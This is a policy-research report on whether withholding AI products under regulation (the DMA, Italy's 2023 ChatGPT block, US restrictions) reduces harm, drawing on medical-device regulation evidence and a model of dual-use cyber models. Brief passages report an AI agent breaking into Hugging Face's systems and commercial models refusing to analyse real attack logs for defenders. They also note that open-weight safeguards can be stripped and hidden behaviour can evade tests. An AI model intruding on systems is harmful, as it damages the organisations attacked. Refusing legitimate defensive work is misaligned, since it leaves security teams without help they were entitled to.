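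Outside AI, the evidence is mixed on whether the DMA helps smaller companies. Reuters reported in April 2024 that several small browser makers had gained users after the act required phones to offer a choice of browsers. One of them, Aloha, said its EU users had risen by 250% in a month. Those gains, though, came from a gatekeeper complying with the act, not from one withdrawing. Google said later that year that its changes to hotel search had cut free clicks to hotels' own websites by up to 30% and helped large booking intermediaries. Google dislikes the act and had a reason to publicise that number, but the example illustrates how other large companies can benefit when one pulls back.

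Withholding can also hurt small firms directly. European AI start-ups are often customers of the largest developers rather than their rivals, and they lost access to a free model when Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded them. The French developer Mistral may have benefited, but there is no good estimate of how much.

The idea that withholding a product makes room for competitors fits Siri AI less well. The DMA entitles rivals only to the access that Apple's own assistant has, so as long as Apple keeps Siri AI off European iPhones, makers of rival assistants have to wait for the deeper control of the phone that would let them compete on equal terms.

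## Where use and development go when a product is withheld

People who cannot get a product may do without it, find a way to keep using it, or choose another one. Something close to an experiment on this took place in Italy in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable nationwide overnight and returned four weeks later.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details to other users. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI without warning to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the order, which restricted data processing rather than the chatbot itself. OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking visitors with Italian internet addresses.

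The Garante's *ChatGPT* notice, published on 12 April, set out the Italian regulator's terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people signed up, ask Italians their age, and stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that training and have false statements about them corrected or erased. Later deadlines included 15 May for a publicity campaign and 30 September for a working age-verification system.

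ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 16 days after OpenAI learned the regulator's terms. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes a new information page for users and non-users, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI opened its objection form to all Europeans. The quick return is what one would expect if uncertainty about the regulator's demands had been the main obstacle, although OpenAI also had a large market to win back.

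The legal question took much longer. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the alleged breaches, including that OpenAI began training without first identifying a legal basis, lacked adequate age checks and did not carry out the required campaign. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court annulled the decision in March 2026 because the Garante lacked jurisdiction, without examining the alleged breaches.

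### What happened to Italian programmers

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first study of the block, compared about 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, users in Italy were about 50% less likely to publish a finished version of a program. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation and was gone by the third working day. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

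Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. They recorded whether each person did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which happened on about 23% of days. The block had no significant effect overall. Based on their standard errors, the true effect was probably between a 4% fall and a 9% rise, which rules out a 50% drop in general output.

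The overall figure combines groups that responded differently. Less experienced users became about 8% more likely to do productive work, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer reported problems, though that result is only weakly significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down, but concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them. They measure experience by the age of a user's GitHub account, which is a rough proxy.

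*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of 88,022 developers, found that Italians' productivity was 6.4% lower during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. It measured how much people did over the whole block, while Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure covered four days and recorded only whether people did anything. All of this evidence concerns ChatGPT as it was in 2023. Losing a present-day coding agent for a month would reduce a programmer's output far more.

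Many Italians did not give the service up. In the 2023 paper, Google searches for tools that get around national blocks rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day, then faded over the next three. The number of people using one such tool rose by about 9% for the week. Not everyone who searched for a tool necessarily used one, and the data do not show what people did with the tools. Still, both increases suggest that people were getting around the block, which Kreitmeir and Raschky note was easy to evade.

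### What happened to Italian companies

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the share prices of 228 listed Italian firms with those of 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and in the UK, matched by industry, size and profitability. During the block, Italian firms in the sectors most exposed to generative AI, information and professional services, underperformed their counterparts abroad by about 9%. Small and young companies also did worse than large and old ones, by about 7%. There was no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

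Four weeks without ChatGPT cannot explain an effect as large as 9 per cent. A company valued at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about half a per cent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors must have expected a lasting loss, or something else pushed these shares down. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors remained unsure about future privacy regulation. If so, the result is evidence of a cost of regulatory uncertainty. But bad news about a few big companies could also have produced it, since the estimates give large firms more weight. The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that exposed firms react more to any bad news about Italy, by checking how their shares responded when the country's credit outlook was downgraded in 2022.

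Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people covering the same company. During the block, analysts based in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast than analysts based abroad. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI, so the block did reduce use in some offices. Many employers forbid circumvention tools on their networks, which probably explains why the block affected banks more than programmers at home.

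There is little sign that the block made people who kept using AI tools safer. Those who evaded it used the same ChatGPT, without the notices or age questions that the Garante wanted. Those who switched had few alternatives. GitHub's coding assistant and Microsoft's Bing chatbot remained available, and both ran on OpenAI models. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard, but Google did not open Bard in the EU until July. The substitutes were therefore similar to ChatGPT and probably about as safe.

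### Chinese models in American companies

Substitutes today can differ much more from the original. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one assistant built this way handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

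Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that, according to the committees, these companies turned to Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. No regulator had taken American models away. Airbnb could have bought one at any time, and the investigation began in April 2026, before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. The companies' choice is evidence of how easily businesses change supplier, which matters for any future withholding, but it is not evidence that withholding has driven them to China.

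The chairmen do find that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance. If American developers keep their best weights private, for whatever mix of commercial, safety and legal reasons, customers who want to run a model on their own machines will look elsewhere. How often this happens is unknown, partly because users can adapt and rename a model without disclosing where it came from. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

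Nobody seems to have published usage figures for the June withdrawal, the obvious place to look for switching. Fable was unavailable for 19 days. Its users could go back to Anthropic's older models or use a rival's, and few companies would rebuild their software around a Chinese model because of a three-week gap. A longer absence, or a second one, might lead more of them to do so.

How much it matters if Chinese substitutes have weaker safeguards depends on who uses them and for what. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports the chairmen's warning that models trained on the outputs of American ones may lack the originals' safeguards. The chairmen also say that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars of computing. Missing safeguards matter a great deal when the user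 wants to break into computers, but little for an assistant that rebooks holidays, where hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss is the more relevant worry.

In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted in April. The developer competes with Zhipu, and the US standards agency NIST found only that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If the comparison is right, Anthropic's restriction kept that level of ability out of general circulation for about five months. Defenders could use those months, but the ability then became available in an open-weight model that has weaker safeguards and that nobody can recall.

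Users who depend on Chinese models also risk having them withheld. The chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

### Threats to leave

Companies often warn that regulation will drive developers out. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI law but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

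Similar warnings followed in California the next year over SB 1047. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes, be able to shut the model down, and submit to yearly outside audits. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over California's rules, one of the few reported cases of an AI developer delaying an investment for that reason. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would achieve nothing, since the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters.

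Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the threat to leave was never tested. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. A month later, in an agreement over its corporate restructuring, OpenAI promised the state's attorney general that it would stay in California. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published its compliance framework in December, shortly before the law took effect. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer leaving the state because of SB 53.

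That doesn't prove the warnings about SB 1047 were empty, because the two laws differ in cost. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, with fines of up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first serious violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing. OpenAI also made its promise as part of a bargain over something it badly wanted. Still, Wiener's argument applies to both laws. A developer can avoid a rule based on where it sells only by giving up the customers there, and California has too many customers to give up.

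A company can sometimes change which law covers its users without relocating any staff. In April 2018, weeks before GDPR applied, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent. Those users would otherwise have gained rights under European law. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere, but voluntary controls are weaker than rights that a regulator can enforce. The change was easy for Facebook to make, so it is a better guide to likely behaviour than a threat to relocate thousands of engineers.

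### The Brussels effect

A strict rule can also spread beyond the place that made it. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies follow EU rules worldwide, or other governments copy them. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act, then a draft, would have this effect.

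They argue that companies are more likely to apply an EU rule everywhere if the EU market is large and attractive, the rule is stricter than those elsewhere, and regulators can enforce it. It also helps if customers and companies can't easily avoid the rule by leaving the market, and if running separate versions of a product costs more than complying everywhere. Suppose it would cost a developer €2 million a year to extend an EU safeguard to the rest of the world, and €5 million a year to keep a separate European version. The developer would sell one version. It would sell two if a setting that recognises the user's country could keep them separate for €100,000 a year.

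The cost of making separate versions depends on how early in production a rule applies. A rule about training data affects the whole model, and training a second one is very expensive, whereas a rule about notices or buttons affects only the interface. The cases since 2022 follow this pattern closely.

| Case | Cost of treating one group separately | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule on charging ports | High, since it means two kinds of iPhone | Apple switched to USB-C worldwide in 2023 |
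| ChatGPT objection form, 2023 | Low | OpenAI offered it to Europeans |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Low, a clause in the licence | Meta excluded Europeans |
| Siri AI under the DMA | Low, features switched off by region | Apple withheld it from European iPhones |
| US ban on foreign users of Fable, 2026 | Prohibitive, since Anthropic could not check nationality | Anthropic switched it off for everyone |

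The last row concerns a US rule rather than an EU one, but the mechanism is the same as in the Brussels effect, since a rule about foreigners ended up applying to everyone.

Some apparent spillovers from European rules have other explanations. Days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. Its technology chief, Mira Murati, told Reuters that the feature came from months of work, not from the Italian block. Frontier developers mostly apply a single safety framework to a model wherever they sell it, as the theory would predict, but Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs before the EU adopted the AI Act. The law may be useful in holding them to these frameworks. The clearest evidence of a spillover still comes from GDPR, where Peukert and colleagues found that websites extended European practices to visitors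 elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction has not been tested. They expected the effect to be strongest for high-risk systems sold by large American technology companies, and the rules for those systems will not apply until December 2027. Many member states have also been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and companies have little reason to apply a standard elsewhere if nobody enforces it in the EU. Other governments have copied parts of the approach, including South Korea, whose law took effect in January 2026, but the White House is trying to override American state laws that resemble it.

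### Which risks stop at a border

Withholding works best against harms that reach people through their own use of a product, or through its use by a local business. An unfair hiring tool that no Italian employer can buy will not reject Italian applicants. A chatbot that gives children bad advice does less damage in a country where most children can't reach it. Evasion and switching reduce these gains, but the Italian analysts' behaviour suggests that a block binds organisations with compliance departments, which are also the main buyers of tools for hiring, lending and insurance.

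Withholding a product protects privacy only in part. Keeping ChatGPT out of Italy stopped most Italians from entering new private information into it. But Italian web pages were still in the training data, and someone in Chicago could still ask the model about a person in Milan. Only a change to the model or its filters protects that person, so the Garante's demands about correction and objection mattered more than the four-week withdrawal.

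Withholding a model from a country does not stop harms that arrive there over a network. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, reportedly using a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No Korean decision about which chatbots to allow would have prevented this, since the attacker could run the software from anywhere. The same is true of automated fraud and of biological weapons made with a model's help, whose effects could cross borders even if the model's user never did. A country that keeps a hosted model out of its market loses the model's benefits but remains exposed to nearly all of the danger from these risks. Only the developer can change that, by restricting dangerous users everywhere or, for open weights, by not publishing them.

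Danger can also come from inside the developer, if an employee steals a model or the model does damage while the company uses it for research. Rules for products on the market rarely cover internal deployment, although SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from it. The laboratory's location matters a good deal for these risks, so safety would suffer more if a developer moved to a laxer jurisdiction than if it withheld any product.

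## Evidence from medicine on regulatory delay and safety

No study of AI regulation has measured both how long a rule kept products off the market and how much harm the products did once in use. Medical researchers have measured both, though seldom in the same study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new drugs and high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them, so there are records of how long each approval took. Regulators in the US and Europe also publish warnings and recalls.

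### The first device of its kind waits longest

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA groups devices into narrow categories by design and use. The first device in a category took 34% (7.2 months) longer to win approval than the next company's device submitted after that approval. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same figures. For drugs, reviews were slightly longer for later entrants.

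A pioneering device has its market to itself for 3.8 years on average, so a seven-month delay is expensive. Stern estimated that such a delay costs the company at least $6.7 million in returns its capital could have earned elsewhere, about 7% of the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

Small firms should find that cost hardest to bear, and they seem to pioneer less. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, small private firms accounted for 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on the definition of "small". The difference was weakly significant under two of the three definitions and not significant under the third. Small firms may also avoid pioneering because the research costs more.

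The longer wait could mean that the FDA needed time to understand a new technology, or that nobody yet knew what evidence an application should contain. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, help distinguish between these explanations. The FDA approved the first one in 1984, but from 1997 it put some models in new categories because of design changes such as a second electrode. The technology was familiar by then, yet approval still took longer for the first device in each new category.

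Stern found the same pattern across eight groups of heart devices. Being first in a category added five to seven months to approval times, even after controlling for whether the technology was new. New technology had no detectable effect of its own, but the margin of error on that estimate is about 11 months in either direction, so the FDA's unfamiliarity with a technology may still matter a good deal.

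### What published guidance changed

The FDA sometimes publishes guidance listing the tests and data it expects for a type of device. Between 2008 and 2010 it did so for four types of heart device that were already on sale. Stern compared average review times before and after the guidance.

| Device type | Applications | Before guidance (months) | After guidance (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 9 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
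| Other stents | 42 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 6 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Ablation catheters | 7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |

These averages don't account for other differences between the applications. Stern matched each one with two similar applications for heart devices that never received guidance, and estimated that guidance shortened reviews by 6.1 months, or 41%. The legal standard, reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, was the same before and after the guidance. The comparison therefore comes closer than any of the GDPR studies to separating the effect of uncertainty from that of stringency.

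The study is still small, with only 15 applications submitted after the guidance. Stern ended the main dataset in 2007 because data for recent years would include only the applications that the FDA had approved quickly. The guidance analysis had to use later applications, which probably makes reviews after the guidance look shorter than they were. Matching applications by year of submission should remove some of that bias. The FDA also chose which devices to write about and may have picked those it understood best. Companies may have responded to the guidance by spending longer on preparation, which review time leaves out because it starts when a company applies.

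Stern took no position on whether faster reviews made patients less safe. Still, clear guidance can save time without reducing testing. In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular believed the FDA was close to approving its device for shrinking enlarged hearts. The agency instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. If Acorn had known from the start how large a trial the FDA wanted, it could have run that trial first.

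Regulators may not know enough to give such guidance early. In 2002, the FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine. It published guidance in 2008, after receiving applications for five such stents and approving four. By then it had seen trials from several companies. The European Commission can decide which AI systems count as high-risk without that kind of experience, but writing technical standards for accuracy or robustness may require it.

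Unclear rules can also affect which companies enter a market. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, some participants argued that pharmaceutical companies hold back because of regulatory uncertainty and leave more of the field to start-ups, which have less stringent safeguards. The chief executive of one start-up said other start-ups had recommended avoiding heavily regulated routes to market. This is only suggestive evidence that uncertainty shifts business to less careful suppliers, because some participants worked for pharmaceutical companies and had reason to see their own caution as responsible.

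### When suppliers fear lawsuits

Fear of liability can also keep products off the market when the fearful company only supplies a material used in them. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied American medical implants around 1990. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants began to break apart inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had much more money. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the business. It faced 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

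DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Companies that made heart valves or pacemakers lost access to materials because of failures in other companies' jaw and breast implants.

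Between 1990 and 1995, implant patents fell 36% below the level that Galasso and Luo would have expected from the trend in other medical devices. Something else could have caused the fall, so they ran several checks:

- They excluded jaw and breast implants, where patients' fears and manufacturers' own legal troubles were most severe.
- They found no significant difference in trend between implants and other devices before 1990.
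- They compared American implant makers with foreign ones. Both could be sued in the United States and both faced nervous patients, but foreign firms could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. Patents by American firms fell even relative to those by foreign firms.
- They excluded companies that patented both implants and other devices, in case these had simply moved their research. This reduced the estimated fall by at most 17%.

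FDA approval records also showed a relative decline in implants. The comparison with foreign manufacturers is the most persuasive check because falling demand for implants should have hurt both groups.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the law. Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative, and other changes could have contributed over such a long interval. Patenting did not rise above its expected level to make up for the earlier fall, so many of the missing inventions were probably lost rather than postponed. If companies had only been waiting for legal clarity, as in the theory of the option value of waiting, a surge of delayed patents should have followed the law.

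The case is weaker evidence about uncertainty than Stern's. DuPont did not foresee the lawsuits, but the cost of defending itself was enough reason to leave, because even a company certain of winning would not spend $40 million to protect a few thousand dollars in sales. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more but do not estimate how many injuries the absence of those devices prevented.

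The same could happen with AI, because one developer may supply a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses. If medical advice brought in little revenue and many lawsuits, the developer could forbid that use, and companies building medical tools on its model would have to find another. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this might happen. But their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), suggests that the effect does not usually spread so far. In that study, lawsuits reduced new product launches by the defendants and by other companies selling the same kind of device, but not in other categories, and patenting did not slow. The damage around 1990 probably spread because so many manufacturers depended on the same few suppliers.

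### Devices that reached Europe first

For years, medical devices often reached European patients long before American ones. European certifiers accepted evidence that a high-risk device was safe and worked as its maker intended, while the FDA usually wanted a clinical trial showing that it helped patients. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found that American approval came three to seven years after European approval for the heart and blood-vessel devices they examined.

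Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the EU market between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 that Europe approved first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 that the United States approved first. After adjustment for other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe (margin of error 1.4 to 6.2).

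Part of that gap probably reflects which devices companies took to Europe first. A company with weak evidence had good reason to start there, so those devices might have caused more problems under any rules. American regulators had not approved 103 of the 232. The sample also leaves out any device that failed in the United States before reaching Europe, which makes the American record look better. Finally, a count of alerts includes only problems that somebody noticed, and it leaves out the patients whom a device helped while Americans were waiting for it.

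Earlier evidence was even thinner. A 2012 review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, found only one direct comparison of European and American recalls, a consulting firm's report paid for by an industry association. The review also describes a British study that asked manufacturers for details about 192 devices with safety problems and received details about four of them.

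Early approval may also have helped European patients less than it seemed to. A researcher on the 2016 study told the cardiology news site TCTMD that European doctors seemed to be waiting for American trial results before recommending new devices. If so, Europe was relying partly on trials that American rules required.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) weighs the benefits of testing stents against the harm from delay. More testing tells doctors which stents work, but fewer stents are available and they arrive later. In Grennan and Town's model, American testing requirements were indistinguishable from the best possible policy, and Europe would have gained from more testing. Monitoring stents after approval could have brought further gains. This is stronger support for testing than a count of recalls because it includes what patients lose by waiting.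 However, the results depend on a model of one product, and in a summary for LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town advise care in applying them more widely.

Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, finds by contrast that when the FDA moved types of device into less strictly regulated classes, innovation increased, most of all among smaller firms with little regulatory experience, and severe injuries and other serious events did not become more common. Rogers argues that the threat of lawsuits can partly replace review before sale. But the FDA presumably relaxed the rules for devices it already understood well, so the result is weak evidence about products that are new to everyone.

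### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for deciding on new drugs, in return for fees from applicants. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, examined whether drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the ratio, but a difference remained.

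The percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

Rushed decisions may explain why drugs approved near a deadline had more problems. Alternatively, reviewers may approve easy drugs early and debate the doubtful ones until the deadline, in which case the doubtful drugs would have had more problems even without a deadline. The drugs approved near a deadline had also been under review longer than those approved well before it, so the result can't mean that a longer review always makes a drug safer.

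Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues. They argued that it left out obvious confounding factors and contained clear data errors, and they reran the analysis with corrected data. All three worked at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the agency had already been right about errors in the 2008 data. The harm to safety from review deadlines is therefore less certain than the benefit of testing devices.

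### Time spent on testing

Evidence from medical devices in Europe and the United States supports delay when companies use it to test their products. In the United States, trials take up much of that time. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, examined 27 devices that met an unmet medical need and found that the main trial lasted a median of three years.

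Europe has since tightened its rules, and not all of the added time is spent on testing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate for medical devices. A substantial share of that is spent waiting for the review to start and for the certificate to be issued. The figures come from a voluntary industry survey, and the review notes that some of them are inconsistent. If they are roughly right, patients wait months for steps that produce no new evidence about whether a device is safe.

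General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the clinical trial. A stent trial can compare patients with and without the stent on a few outcomes, such as heart attacks. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and some of its worst possible harms depend on rare malicious users, whom a trial of ordinary users would probably not include. Researchers can, however, test AI built for a single medical task on patients, much as they would a device. For other AI products, evidence from medicine cannot show how much a month of testing would improve safety, or whether developers would use a delay for testing at all.

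AI products also change after release. A stent stays the same once implanted, while a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot every few weeks. A long test before launch is less useful if the tested version is soon replaced. The developer can also correct or switch off a hosted model for every user at once, whereas removing a faulty implant may take surgery. Both differences strengthen the case for monitoring hosted AI after release.

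National borders also restrict access to medical devices more than access to software. An American who wanted a stent approved only in Europe generally had to travel there to have it implanted, whereas people in Italy could still use ChatGPT when it was blocked there in April 2023 by using a tool that hid their location.

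## Does withholding AI products reduce harm?

Delay made medical devices safer when the devices were risky and their makers spent the time on testing. But AI developers in Europe have mostly withheld products because they were unsure about personal data rules, so those products were not necessarily the dangerous ones.

### Whether companies withhold the risky products

In GovAI's launch records, image, audio and real-time video models seemed to face greater barriers than text models. GDPR requires a company to justify its use of personal data, but not to show that its model can't help someone break into a computer. A model that reads photographs of faces therefore raises more questions under GDPR than a model trained on computer code, although the code model may be much more useful to a hacker.

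In September 2024, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded Europeans from its image-reading models. Europeans could still download Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger text-only model that Meta had released two months earlier. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the two best-performing open-weight models of early 2025. If any of these models could have helped with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, it was probably Llama 3.1 405B, because both tasks depend mostly on written instructions and code.

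Models that work with images and sound have dangers of their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, though nobody has good data on how common it is. These harms come from models that produce pictures and voices. The Llama models that Meta withheld from Europe could read pictures but not produce them, so withholding them did little to prevent fakes.

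If companies withheld releases without regard to danger, the 11% of releases that reached the EU late or never would include about 11% of the dangerous ones. The true share is probably lower, because the most capable models tend to be the most dangerous and EU users had to wait for the top-ranked model only once. The holds were better targeted at privacy risks. The American holds of June 2026 also targeted a dangerous ability, hacking, though Anthropic found that weaker models could do much of what had alarmed officials.

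### How withholding delays attackers and defenders

How withholding a dangerous model affects safety depends on who goes without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines this for a "dual-use" model, which helps both attackers and defenders, for example by finding flaws in software. In the paper, the developer has already built the model and must decide whether to keep control of it or publish its weights.

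Commey divides the model's potential users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders include small organisations and open-source maintainers, who often lack these options. Casual misusers would misuse a public model but have almost no way to get a substitute for a restricted one.

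While the developer restricts the model, each group obtains substitutes at its own rate, *λ*, measured per year. The chance that a member of the group has one after *t* years is

*1 − e^(−λt)*

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute.

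If the developer publishes the weights instead, everyone has the capability at once. Publication therefore adds something only for people who would still have been without a substitute, and the expected gain is

*q × e^(−λt)*

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. The table gives the gains after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1).

| Group | Substitute rate per year | Chance of having a substitute | Gain from publication |
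|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Withholding the model thus hinders defenders more than it hinders the sophisticated adversaries it is supposed to stop. But it hinders casual misusers most, and that may be reason enough to withhold it.

Commey weighs the protection that defenders gain against the harm from casual misusers and sophisticated adversaries, plus a penalty for publication because published weights can't be recalled. Suppose, leaving out the penalty, that a given amount of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a sophisticated adversary's. Defenders then gain 0.11 more than adversaries. Publication reduces harm overall only if casual misusers, taken together, do less than about a ninth as much harm with the same capability as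 sophisticated adversaries do. That might be true of a tool for spying on governments, which takes skill to use, but not of a tool for making fraudulent phone calls.

### What could reverse the result

The advantage for defenders is small and depends on the model being about equally useful to both sides. In Commey's baseline, the model is 16% more useful to adversaries, which changes the gains to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Above about 28%, adversaries would gain more than defenders.

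The case against withholding also depends on adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders do. In one of Commey's test cases, defenders find them much faster, at a rate of 1.5 compared with 0.2 for adversaries. Publication then adds 0.82 to adversaries' capability and only 0.22 to defenders'.

Access to published weights can be unequal too. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that an organisation needs at least $200,000 of specialised chips to run Llama 3.1 405B on its own machines, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 such chips for its Kimi K3 model. A state agency can afford that but a small hospital cannot. Defenders can rent computing power or use smaller versions, but that takes time. When Commey adds such delays to the baseline, immediate publication with safeguards beats giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders start using the model before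 adversaries do.

Commey also simplifies by assuming that the rates never change, that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that each group finds substitutes independently. The last assumption rules out a single leak that reaches everyone on the same day. Most importantly, the rates are illustrative, and Commey lists the time that attackers and defenders need to get a substitute among the quantities nobody has measured.

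The closest measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026, as Commey reports, that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. These gaps between release dates don't measure how long an attacker needs to obtain and use a model. But if sophisticated adversaries needed only six months on average, they would have about a 14% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and withholding a model for longer than that would barely affect them.

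Restrictions can hinder defenders in an emergency, as in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because their safeguards blocked the real attack commands in the evidence. The team completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This is one case, and nobody has published how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get an exemption.

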